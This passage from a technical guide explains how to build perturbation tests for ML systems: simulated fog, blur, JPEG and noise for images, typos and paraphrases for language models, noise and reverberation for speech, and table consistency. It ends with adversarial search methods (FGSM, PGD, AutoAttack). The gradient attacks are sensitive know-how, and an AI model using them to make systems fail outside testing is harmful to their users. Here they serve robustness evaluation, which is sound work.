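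This kind of smear comes from the sensor moving charge along a column, not from camera movement. Each pixel's charge passes the bright spot and picks up some extra light. A program can simulate this by adding a fixed fraction s of the column's total light to each pixel in the column. The total in the example is 2.8, so s = 0.05 adds 0.14 to each pixel and produces a pale vertical stripe.

An ordinary photograph would have stored the 2 as 1, so the program needs an assumed value for the true brightness of each lamp or reflection. Engineers should also check which sensor their camera has, because these effects are much less likely with CMOS sensors, which most current cameras use and which don't move charge along columns. Lens glare may matter more. NRTK lists it as a risk because it can hide objects and disrupt automatic exposure, but has no function to simulate it.

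### Partial cover and weather

To cover part of a sign, a program uses a mask M, which is 1 where the covering object hides the sign, 0 elsewhere, and in between at soft edges:

x′ = (1 − M)x + Mo

Here o is the picture of the covering object. In a crop of 48 by 48 pixels, the 15% limit allows it to cover about 346 pixels. Black rectangles are easy to make, but their sharp edges don't look much like a leaf. If a photograph of a leaf is used instead, its lighting has to match the image's. Water drops on a lens need another method because they bend the image behind them. NRTK's version takes a range of drop sizes and the number of drops as parameters.

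For fog, Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model:

x′ = xt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

A is the brightness of the foggy air, d the distance to the object, and t the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With visibility defined as in the sign specification, the density β is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 150 metres, β is 0.02 per metre, so t is 0.67 for a sign at 20 metres and 0.37, the specified limit, for one at 50 metres. With A = 0.8, the brightness of a white area on the sign at 50 metres changes from 0.9 to 0.84 and that of a black area from 0.1 to 0.54, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.3. The model assumes even fog in daylight and doesn't reproduce the glow around headlights at night.

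ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. It adds a random cloud pattern f, with values from 0 to 1, and scales the result back down. For an image x whose brightest value is 1, the formula is (x + cf)/(1 + c), with c = 1.5 at step 1 and c = 3 at step 5. This reduces the image's own contrast to 40% at step 1 and 25% at step 5. The mildest step comes close to the sign specification's limit of 37%, and the others fall below it. Ignoring distance may help explain why Agnihotri and colleagues found that synthetic fog was a weak predictor of performance in real fog.

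For snow, the ImageNet-C code keeps the brightest specks of a random noise pattern, stretches them into streaks, and adds them to a whitened copy of the photograph. It doesn't build up snow on the ground or on the sign. For frost, the code computes a weighted sum of the photograph and a picture of ice. At step 1 the weights are 1 and 0.4, so a pixel of 200 under ice of 180 reaches 272 and is clipped to 255.

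### Compression

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. A strength of 37 with a step size of 10 becomes 4, which decodes as 40. With a step size of 80 it becomes 0, and the pattern disappears. Lower quality settings use larger step sizes.

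*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) tested quality settings from 2 to 20 because first trials showed little loss of accuracy between 100 and 20. Current networks may behave differently, but the result suggests that evenly spaced settings from 1 to 100 would waste most of the test images.

The position of the blocks can matter too. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) cites earlier tests of cropping, which misaligns the grid of blocks. If a camera system compresses the full frame and then crops it to the sign, block edges can fall anywhere in the crop, whereas compressing the finished crop always puts them in the same places.

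Many vehicle cameras send video, and video compression also uses information from neighbouring frames. To imitate this from a single photograph, Kar and colleagues move a virtual camera through the scene to make a short video, compress it with H.265, and keep one frame.

### Order, resizing and image size

A program that combines perturbations should apply them in the order they occur when an image is captured and processed: fog, blur, exposure, sensor noise, clipping and rounding, compression, cropping, and resizing for the network. A different order can change their strength considerably. For example, if the program adds noise and then blurs a row of pixels with weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the blur reduces the noise to 61% of its original standard deviation. In a camera, motion blurs the image before the sensor adds noise, so the noise should keep its full strength.

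Shrinking an image has a similar effect. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so σ = 0.04 in the full frame becomes 0.02 in the smaller image. Engineers who measured the noise at full size should add it before shrinking.

If the base photograph has a high resolution, the program should shrink it to the scale of the vehicle's camera before applying the camera's perturbations. For example, if the sign is 240 pixels wide in the photograph but would be only 24 pixels wide in the camera's image, the program should first shrink it to 24 pixels. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) similarly resizes images before degrading them, because the same reduction factor harms large images less. Reducing the sign to a quarter of its width would leave 60 pixels of the large version but only 6 of the small one.

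The resizing method also needs to be recorded. Halving the row 0, 1, 0, 1 by keeping every second pixel gives 0, 0 or 1, 1, but averaging each pair gives 0.5, 0.5. The default method can change between versions of a library. Pillow, a common Python imaging library, switched its default from copying the nearest pixel to a smoother method in version 7.0.

Even a severity number means little without the image size. These are the values in YAMLE's copy of the ImageNet-C code:

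| Perturbation and parameter | Steps 1 to 5, images at least 65 pixels wide | Steps 1 to 5, images up to 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ | 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Gaussian blur, width in pixels | 1 to 6 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Contrast, c | 0.4 to 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.15 |
| JPEG quality | 25 to 7 | 80 to 40 |

The strongest JPEG step for small images is milder than the weakest one for large images, so two networks that both "pass step 5" may have passed very different tests.

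### Random seeds and stored files

Noise, fog patterns and blur angles depend on random numbers. Starting the random number generator from the same seed reproduces them only if the program draws the numbers in the same order. YAMLE's functions share one generator, so the noise on an image depends on how many images came before it. Computing a separate seed from each image's name and perturbation removes this dependence.

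It also helps to use the same random pattern n at every severity of an image and change only σ, so that a falling margin reflects stronger noise rather than an unlucky new pattern. One pattern may still be unrepresentative, so engineers should repeat the test with others. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of images, used five seeds for its tests with Gaussian and shot noise.

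Saving the finished images removes the dependence on code and seeds. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, a copy of the ImageNet-C project's instructions, strongly recommends the stored files over corruptions computed in memory, so that every evaluator uses the same images. But the files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has some JPEG distortion. Taori and colleagues treated stored and in-memory versions as separate tests because the compression can noticeably change accuracy.

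TensorFlow's version of ImageNet-C fixes the random numbers so that anyone can regenerate the same data. Its developers still had to correct the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing in version 3.1.0. Anyone reporting a score should therefore state which version of the test set they used.

Saving a new test set in a lossless format such as PNG keeps unplanned compression artifacts from affecting the results. Engineers should also crop, resize and save the unperturbed base images in the same way as the perturbed ones. If accuracy drops on these base images, the preparation caused the drop.

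### Using depth and rendered scenes

A single blur kernel blurs a nearby post and a distant hill equally, so Kar and colleagues vary the blur with the distance to each part of the scene. For an out-of-focus image, they divide the scene into layers by distance, blur each layer by the amount that a simple camera model predicts, and recombine the layers. For motion blur, they turn the photograph into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera through it, fill the gaps that open up behind objects, and combine the views, which smears nearby objects more than distant ones.

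Simulating changes of light and viewpoint requires a full 3D model. The researchers use the rendering program Blender to add lamps, cast shadows and tilt the camera. They can also move the camera until one object hides part of another. In one such test, a network's recognition of a fridge hardly changed until half the fridge was hidden, while its recognition of a couch declined more steadily.

Few photographs come with measured distances, so a second network often has to estimate them. On 1,280 images with known distances, a vision network's errors under perturbations made from estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors under perturbations made from true depth. That supports using estimated depth to find weaknesses. However, many depth estimators, including the MiDaS network used here, give only relative distances, so fog made from their estimates isn't accurate in metres. For the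 traffic signs, engineers can avoid this problem by recording the distance to each sign. A sign is flat and almost all at one distance, so one value of t is enough for its surface, although the background in the crop needs lower values.

To check realism, Kar and colleagues compared their out-of-focus images with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. The network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, and ordinary uniform blur matched less well. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because After Effects images are also synthetic and the comparison covered only focus. The severity steps also lack physical units. The researchers chose them so that images had about the same average similarity to their originals as in ImageNet-C, which does not measure how often a camera produces that much blur.

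### Generated images and checks on the label

Generative models can produce changes that are hard to write as formulas, such as snow settling on an object. *CNS-Bench* uses Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by text. For each class and type of change, the researchers train a small set of adjustments to the model's constants. They multiply the adjustments by a scale s, so a larger s gives more snow. They apply the adjustments only in the later steps, which keeps the picture's layout roughly the same.

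The base images are also generated. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, misclassified 26% of them before any perturbation, so an evaluator should measure the drop in accuracy relative to the unchanged generated images, not photographs. The scale s has no physical unit, and doubling it does not double the depth of the snow.

A bigger danger is that the model changes the object itself. To detect this, CNS-Bench computes four similarity scores. Two compare the image with a text description of its class, and two compare it with the unchanged image. CNS-Bench removes an image when two of the four scores are too low. On images that people had labelled, this filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of the valid ones. An older filter that relied on text alone removed 90% of the invalid images and 36% of the valid ones.

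The wrongly removed images matter because they are often difficult. With the older filter, ResNet-50's accuracy appeared to fall less than on the images people selected.

The filter's figures also imply that the error rate varies widely with severity. If 100 of 1,000 images have lost their class, the new filter keeps 12 of them in a set of 804, so 1.5% of the labels are wrong. At a stronger step where 500 have lost their class, the same rates would leave 60 of them among the 500 images kept, so 12% of the labels would be wrong. People should therefore check a sample at every step, especially the strongest.

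Formula-based perturbations can also invalidate the label. *SwordBench* leaves out step 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. With speed limit signs, a generative model could make a less obvious error by redrawing a 50 as a clean, readable 60. A general filter might miss this because both images clearly show a speed limit sign. It would be safer to let the model change only the surroundings, keep the face of the sign from the photograph, and apply any fog or blur to it with the formulas above.

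## Perturbing text, speech, sensor data and tables

A program can darken a pixel by one level in 256, but the smallest edit to text changes a whole character, which may preserve the meaning or reverse it. Speech and sensor readings vary smoothly, and the formulas for perturbing them resemble those for images, with time in place of position. Tables mix numbers with categories, and changing a value in one column can make it inconsistent with another column.

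### Typing errors, rewording and layout

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate two kinds of typing error in questions for large language models. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, so "explains" becomes "expkains". A character swap exchanges two adjacent letters, so "melted" becomes "meltde". Severity is the share of words with an error, from 5% to 30%, and each chosen word gets one error.

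Most people read past such errors, but a language model receives tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, rather than individual letters. A separate program first cuts the text into these tokens, and it breaks a misspelt word into unusual pieces.

Digits need to be protected from typing errors because swapping the two characters in "48" gives "84", and a model that then solves the problem with 84 has made no mistake. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for language models, therefore keeps typing errors out of equations and mathematical expressions. Elsewhere, its errors are much denser than Zhu and colleagues'. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being chosen for errors, and each character in a chosen word has a 50% chance of receiving one. *perturber* (2026) addresses such differences between studies with a shared catalogue of 68 defined text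 perturbations in 11 families.

Whether a synonym preserves a sentence's meaning depends on context. "Outspoken" can replace "vocal" in "How can I become more vocal?" but not in "vocal music". *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) combines controlled synonym replacement with changes to sentence structure, and requires the new sentence to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original.

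Paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence, usually with a language model. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o, and people rated its paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 about 98% of the time. Even good paraphrases can make a poor test, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a language model may standardise the wording and so make the question easier.

An evaluator can also add an irrelevant sentence. If a problem asks how many apples Ali has, adding "His sister has 4 pears" does not change the answer, but adding "His sister gives him 4 apples" does. Additions that look usable, such as another number about a related person, are the hardest to ignore.

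Layout changes leave every word in place but add spaces or line breaks, change capitalization, or relabel answer options, for example from A to (1). They can sometimes change the meaning, as when lowercasing "US" turns it into the pronoun "us".

### CheckList and single-word changes

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software with three types of test. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods uses CheckList as an example. The failure rates below illustrate the tests on Google's commercial sentiment classifier as of late 2019 and may not apply to today's products.

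- A minimum functionality test consists of simple examples written to check one ability. Filling in the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which the classifier should label negative. It failed on 76.4% of them.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline. The classifier's output changed in 20.8% of cases.
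- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output one way, if at all. After the addition of "You are lame" or a similar phrase, the sentiment should not become more positive. It did in 34.6% of cases.

A template that combines 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 things produces 1,000 sentences. Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they also work on unlabelled messages. However, a classifier that wrongly classifies both versions of a complaint as positive passes the invariance test, so evaluators who have labels should also check that the answer is right.

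Replacing a single word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer. "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" differ in one word but are not duplicates. Ribeiro and colleagues gave such pairs to two language networks trained to recognise duplicate questions. BERT failed on 98% of the pairs and RoBERTa on 34.4%, although both scored about 91% on the ordinary test set.

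The number of changed words is a poor measure of a perturbation's strength. Automatic synonym finders can make the problem worse because many select words that occur in similar sentences, so they may treat "before" and "after" as synonyms. A safer specification lists the permitted replacements for each word in its context. If each of ten words can stay the same or be replaced by either of two others, the sentence has 3^10, or 59,049, versions, and some proof methods can cover all of them at once.

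Romanou and colleagues also checked whether their riskiest word changes preserved the answer. GPT-5 judged 2,400 perturbed questions and found five that had lost essential information, for example because the program had damaged "greater than" or deleted "of" from a statement about quantities. The true number could be higher, since GPT-5 and the human annotators disagreed on 6% of the examples that both had judged. A program can prevent some of these failures by protecting comparisons, negations and units in the same way as digits.

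### Noise, reverberation and accent in speech

A sound file is a long row of numbers, often 16,000 per second for speech. To add background noise, a program adds a noise recording n to the speech s:

x′ = s + an

The factor a sets the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the average power of the speech, P_s, with that of the scaled noise, a²P_n. The power is the mean of the squared sample values. In decibels (dB):

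SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_s / (a²P_n))

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.04 and a recording of a café has a power of 0.01. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, so the noise needs a power of 0.004. Power grows with the square of the sample values, so the noise samples are multiplied by a = √(0.004/0.01), or about 0.63. At 0 dB the two powers are equal and a = 2.

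Pauses in a recording lower the measured speech power, P_s. If the person speaks for only half of the recording, the average over the whole file is half the power of the speech itself. A program set to 10 dB then adds too little noise, and the ratio during speech is 13 dB. Measuring P_s only where there is speech avoids this error. If the sum of speech and noise exceeds the range of the file format, engineers should turn down the whole mixture, because clipping it would add distortion.

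The kind of noise matters as well as its level, because a steady hum covers the same frequencies throughout, while an announcement contains words that the recogniser might transcribe by mistake. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) uses eight kinds of noise at 10 dB, including typing, a copy machine and airport announcements.

Reverberation is sound that reaches the microphone late, after reflecting off walls and furniture. A room impulse response is a recording of the sound that reaches the microphone after a single sharp click in the room. Convolving speech with this response adds a delayed, weaker copy of each sample for every reflection. If the response is 1, 0, 0.5, the samples 1, 2, 0, 0 become 1, 2, 0.5, 1. A common measure of severity is RT60, the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its power. *Whisper-RIR-Mega*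 (Goswami, 2026) pairs each clean recording with a reverberant copy, first adjusting the energy of the response so that loudness doesn't vary with the choice of room. As with images, the program should apply perturbations in the order they occur during capture, so it should add reverberation before microphone noise.

No simple formula produces a convincing accent, so evaluators record real speakers. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues recorded 90 people reading banking questions from a pool of 200 for *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), and sorted the speakers into four accent groups. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate was 6.0% for clean recordings, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with background noise and 20.0% with other people talking.

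The accent results depended on whether the software processed whole recordings or short chunks. On whole recordings, one recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 11.4% for Scottish speakers, about the same as for the other groups. When it processed the sound in one-second chunks, the Scottish figure rose to 22.2%, while the others stayed at about 13%. There were only about 23 Scottish speakers, so a few difficult voices could account for part of the gap. Unlike a noisy copy, an accented recording has no clean version by the same speaker to compare it with.

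Word error rate also counts every word equally. If "Show spending for the last 60 days" is transcribed with "16" instead of "60", one of seven words is wrong, for an error rate of 14%, the same as if "the" were dropped. But Haq and colleagues found that confusing "sixty" with "sixteen" or "six" made the banking assistant add up spending over the wrong period and give a confident answer. For such a system, the test set should specify the request the assistant is expected to carry out as well as the expected transcript.

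New recordings are a safer source of base inputs than a famous public test set, which can make a speech recogniser look better than it is. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) examined recordings from the European Parliament whose official transcripts contain mistakes, such as leaving out "Thank you" before "Mr. President". The highest-scoring open models often reproduced these mistakes, and some produced the exact number from the transcript after the researchers had silenced it in the audio. In several models, the behaviour persisted after the researchers added noise and reverberation.

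### Sensor readings over time

ISO/IEC's draft mentions power-line noise in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the degradation of sensors. Mains electricity adds a regular wave:

x′(t) = x(t) + A sin(2πft + φ)

The frequency f is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. A is the strength of the wave, and φ determines where in its cycle the wave starts. A program should choose φ at random for each recording, so that heartbeats at the same time in different recordings don't all receive the same disturbance. Many ECG devices filter out the mains frequency, so the program should add the wave before that filter and before reducing the sampling rate. At 80 samples per second, an unfiltered 50 Hz wave looks the same as a 30 Hz wave.

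Drift is a slow change in a sensor's error. The simplest version adds dt to the reading, where d is the drift per day and t is the number of days. A thermometer that drifts by 0.01 °C per day reads 0.9 °C too high after 90 days. A network that must raise an alarm when a freezer is warmer than −18 °C would then receive a reading of −17.6 °C when the true temperature is −18.5 °C. The correct answer is still "no alarm", because the freezer is below the threshold, but no network could determine that from this reading alone. The specification can limit the drift or require regular calibration or a second sensor.

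A test for dropped samples has to handle gaps the way the real system does. Given the readings 20, 21, missing, 25, one system may repeat the 21, another may interpolate 23, and a third may store 0. Removing the missing sample's time slot would be worse, because every later reading would shift earlier, and in a heart recording the heart would seem to beat faster.

The pattern of losses also matters. A ten-second ECG at 250 samples per second has 2,500 samples. Losing 5% of them (125 samples) at scattered points leaves short gaps that are mostly easy to fill. Losing 125 consecutive samples removes half a second, which can hide a whole heartbeat and the evidence for the label. A severity setting therefore needs to specify both the share of samples lost and the length of the longest gap.

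### Keeping table rows consistent

In a table, one field often determines another. Suppose a loan application lists a monthly income of €3,000, a yearly income of €36,000, a monthly repayment of €900 and a repayment share of 30%. If a program raises only the monthly income by 5%, to €3,150, no real applicant could have the resulting values, so a wrong answer on that row is weak evidence of how the network performs on real applications. The program should also recompute the yearly income as €37,800 and the repayment share as 28.6%.

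Other fields limit each other without fixing an exact value. For example, a 25-year-old cannot have worked for 30 years. Many programs store the categories "employed", "self-employed" and "retired" as three columns, with a 1 in exactly one column of each row and 0 in the other two. Adding 0.1 to all three values gives a row that matches no category, and changing "employed" to "retired" is not a small perturbation just because only two numbers change.

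A consistent row can still have the wrong label. If the lender's rule refuses any share above 30%, lowering the income in this example by 1% raises the share to 30.3%, so the correct label becomes a refusal. Engineers should recompute the label where a written rule exists, and otherwise keep the changes within a known measurement or rounding error.

Inconsistent rows occur in practice because people mistype single fields. They belong in a separate test, where the expected answer might be to reject the row and ask for a correction.

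### How current models react

Romanou and colleagues applied their perturbations to six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. For each set they took the most harmful perturbation of each kind and then averaged the resulting drops. The figures are percentage points:

| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
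| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding means five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the question. The figures are higher than a typical drop because they use the worst perturbation. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%. Asking this model to reason step by step reduced its average drop under three kinds of word change only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

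Zhu and colleagues found larger effects with lighter typing errors. With keyboard noise in 10% of words, GPT-5.4's average score across four sets of reasoning questions fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with its reasoning mode on. They tested this model on only 100 questions per set, so the difference between the modes could partly be chance. Filler words such as "um" barely lowered the open models' scores in the main experiment.

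Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. In the main experiment, character swaps at the 10% step cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a control experiment with the same model, problems and severity, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

Irrelevant sentences can lower accuracy more. *DAGGER* (2026) adds them to maths problems in Bangla, which cut the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models trained to reason at length still lost 14 to 20 points.

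In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across versions fell from 28 to 0.5 percentage points.

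This is a strong objection to scores for layout and instructions, but the researchers did not test typing errors. Their own human check also limits the objection, because at least one version of the instructions changed whether Gemma 2 was right on 14% of the science questions and 48% of a harder set. Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, so evaluators should compare each perturbed answer with the answer to its base input.

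*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about images, using 49 kinds of image change. On MMBench, whose questions mostly require looking at the picture, a mild "glass" blur lowered the scores of nine of the models by 8.1 points on average, while a severe loss of brightness lowered them by 1.6. The worst drops, of up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion.

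Some of these changes can alter the correct answer, depending on the question. Inverting the colours lowered scores on MMBench by 10.1 points, but if the question asks for the colour of a car, the inverted picture has a different correct answer. Turning the image upside down can do the same for questions about what is above what. Anyone building a perturbed test set for these models has to check each changed picture together with its question.

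The models can also answer some questions without the image, which makes raw drops in accuracy misleading. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the accuracy that the image adds. For Qwen3-VL-8B, images added 48.2 points on MMBench but only 11.4 on MMMU-Pro, a set of specialist questions. Its worst drop under mild changes was 8.3 points on MMBench, or 17% of the benefit of seeing the image, and 5.2 points on MMMU-Pro, or 46%.

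Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 kinds of corruption in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* and found that mild corruption sometimes raises accuracy. If 30 right answers become wrong and 35 wrong answers become right, the score rises by five answers although 65 have changed. Sui and colleagues chose images whose answers react to corruption, so their test set can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal these opposing changes in any test set.

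## Searching for the worst perturbation within a limit

The perturbations so far came from a fixed rule or a random number generator and did not depend on the network. An optimiser runs the network on a perturbed input, uses the result to choose the next input, and tries to push the margin below zero. This can find failures that random tests usually miss.

### Limits on pixel noise

A search that can change every pixel needs a limit, or it could simply turn the picture into one of another class. Two limits are common for an input x with n values between 0 and 1:

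- The maximum-change limit requires |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. Researchers also write it as ℓ∞.
- The Euclidean limit, or ℓ2, requires √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε. It restricts the total size of the change, so a large change to a few values uses up the allowance.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, shows the difference. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual maximum-change limit is 8/255, so every value can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels at once. The usual Euclidean limit is 0.5, which allows all values to change by about 2.3 levels each, or a single value to change by half the brightness range.

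For the two-pixel network, the allowed perturbations form a square under the maximum-change limit and a circle under the Euclidean limit. The margin first reaches zero at a limit of 0.175 in both cases, because brightening b alone is enough to bring it to zero.

### One gradient step

Most searches over pixels follow the gradient, which gives how fast a quantity rises as each input value rises. The quantity is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss rises as p falls, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 2.3 when p is 0.1, so raising the loss pushes the network towards a wrong answer. Training already uses backpropagation to compute the gradient for the network's parameters, and the same procedure can compute it for the inputs.

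Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss at x. The algorithm has four parts:

1. Run the network on the base input and compute the loss.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every input value.
3. Raise each value that has a positive slope by ε, lower each value that has a negative slope by ε, and leave the rest alone.
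4. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 1 and run the network on the result.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant for a Euclidean limit that divides the gradient by its length, instead of taking signs, and multiplies the result by ε. This gives a step of the allowed length, in which the values with the steepest slopes change most.

Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 values and the weights have an average size of 0.05. If every value moves by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the score moves by about 4.8. If each value moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.09 when the weights are similar in size.

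Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for a search, even in training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made against it with ε = 0.25. Training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel lowered this error rate to only 86.2%.

One step finds the exact worst case if the margin is a linear function of the input and clipping has no effect. In a deep network, the slopes change as the input changes, so the direction that looks worst at the base input may not lead to the worst point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal.

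### Repeated steps with projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard way to test and train networks. Each step has the form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the limit to the nearest point inside it. The algorithm runs as follows:

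1. Start at the base input or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient there and take a step of size α.
3. Project the result. Under a maximum-change limit, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. Under a Euclidean limit, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε if it is longer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network errs or the steps run out.
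5. If there is still no failure, try again from another random point.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, but they acknowledged that an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

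### The two-pixel network at a limit of 0.18

The two-pixel network shows how a search can fail. At the base input, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the ReLU of a − b has slope 1. The ReLU of a + b − 1 is at its corner, where software usually sets the slope to zero. The margin therefore appears to fall only when a falls or b rises. One FGSM step of 0.18 reaches (0.42, 0.58), where the margin is 0.15 and the answer is still right.

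Smaller steps from the same start don't help. They lower a and raise b by equal amounts, so a + b stays at 1 and the second ReLU stays at zero. Once b is larger than a, the first ReLU is zero as well. All slopes are then zero, so the search stops with a margin of 0.15.

Starting the search at (0.65, 0.45) gives a different result. Both ReLUs are above zero there, so a cancels out of the margin, b has a slope of −2, and the search moves only b. A step of 0.18 takes b to 0.63, and the projection brings it back to 0.58. At (0.65, 0.58) the margin is 0.15 + 0.07 − 0.23 = −0.01, so the network makes an error.

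With enough small steps, every search that starts where a + b is above 1 reaches a failure, and every search that starts where it is below 1 ends in the flat area. Each region covers half the square, so five random starts with ten steps of 0.045 each would miss the failure about once in 32 attempts. Fifty random test points would miss it two times in three.

If a search finds no failing input, one may still exist among the points it did not visit. With a limit of 0.17, no failing input exists, and the FGSM step from the base input also ends at a margin of 0.15. That result alone therefore doesn't show whether either square contains a failing input.

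### AutoAttack and the case for a fixed ensemble

Flat areas also occur in real networks. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the slopes of the cross-entropy loss become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers. PGD then finds few failures, although the network is no more robust. Researchers also used to choose PGD's step size and number of starts themselves, so a badly tuned search could make their own defence look strong.

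Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four searches with fixed settings and named the combination AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best input so far.
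- A targeted Auto-PGD aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides the gap between the correct and target classes by a wider gap between scores. With scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the ratio for the runner-up is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5, and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at 0.5.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
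- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 runs of the network and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four searches fail on it. Using different searches matters because any one of them can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy search and zero under the targeted search. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from published defences. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

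Fixed settings also make results from different groups comparable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to these settings, its automatic convergence checks and the diversity of its attacks. But a fixed procedure cannot adapt to a defence that blocks it, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible one. For one network in their study, robust accuracy was 52.4% in the original paper but 18.5% under AutoAttack. According to the public leaderboard RobustBench, many more restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD later lowered this to 7.4%.

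### Searching over rotation, blur and weather

Limits on pixel changes are poorly suited to realistic perturbations. Shifting a sharp picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values greatly, although a person sees the same picture. For rotation, blur or fog, the search can instead vary the perturbation's parameters within the ranges in the specification, so it tries only inputs that the specification allows.

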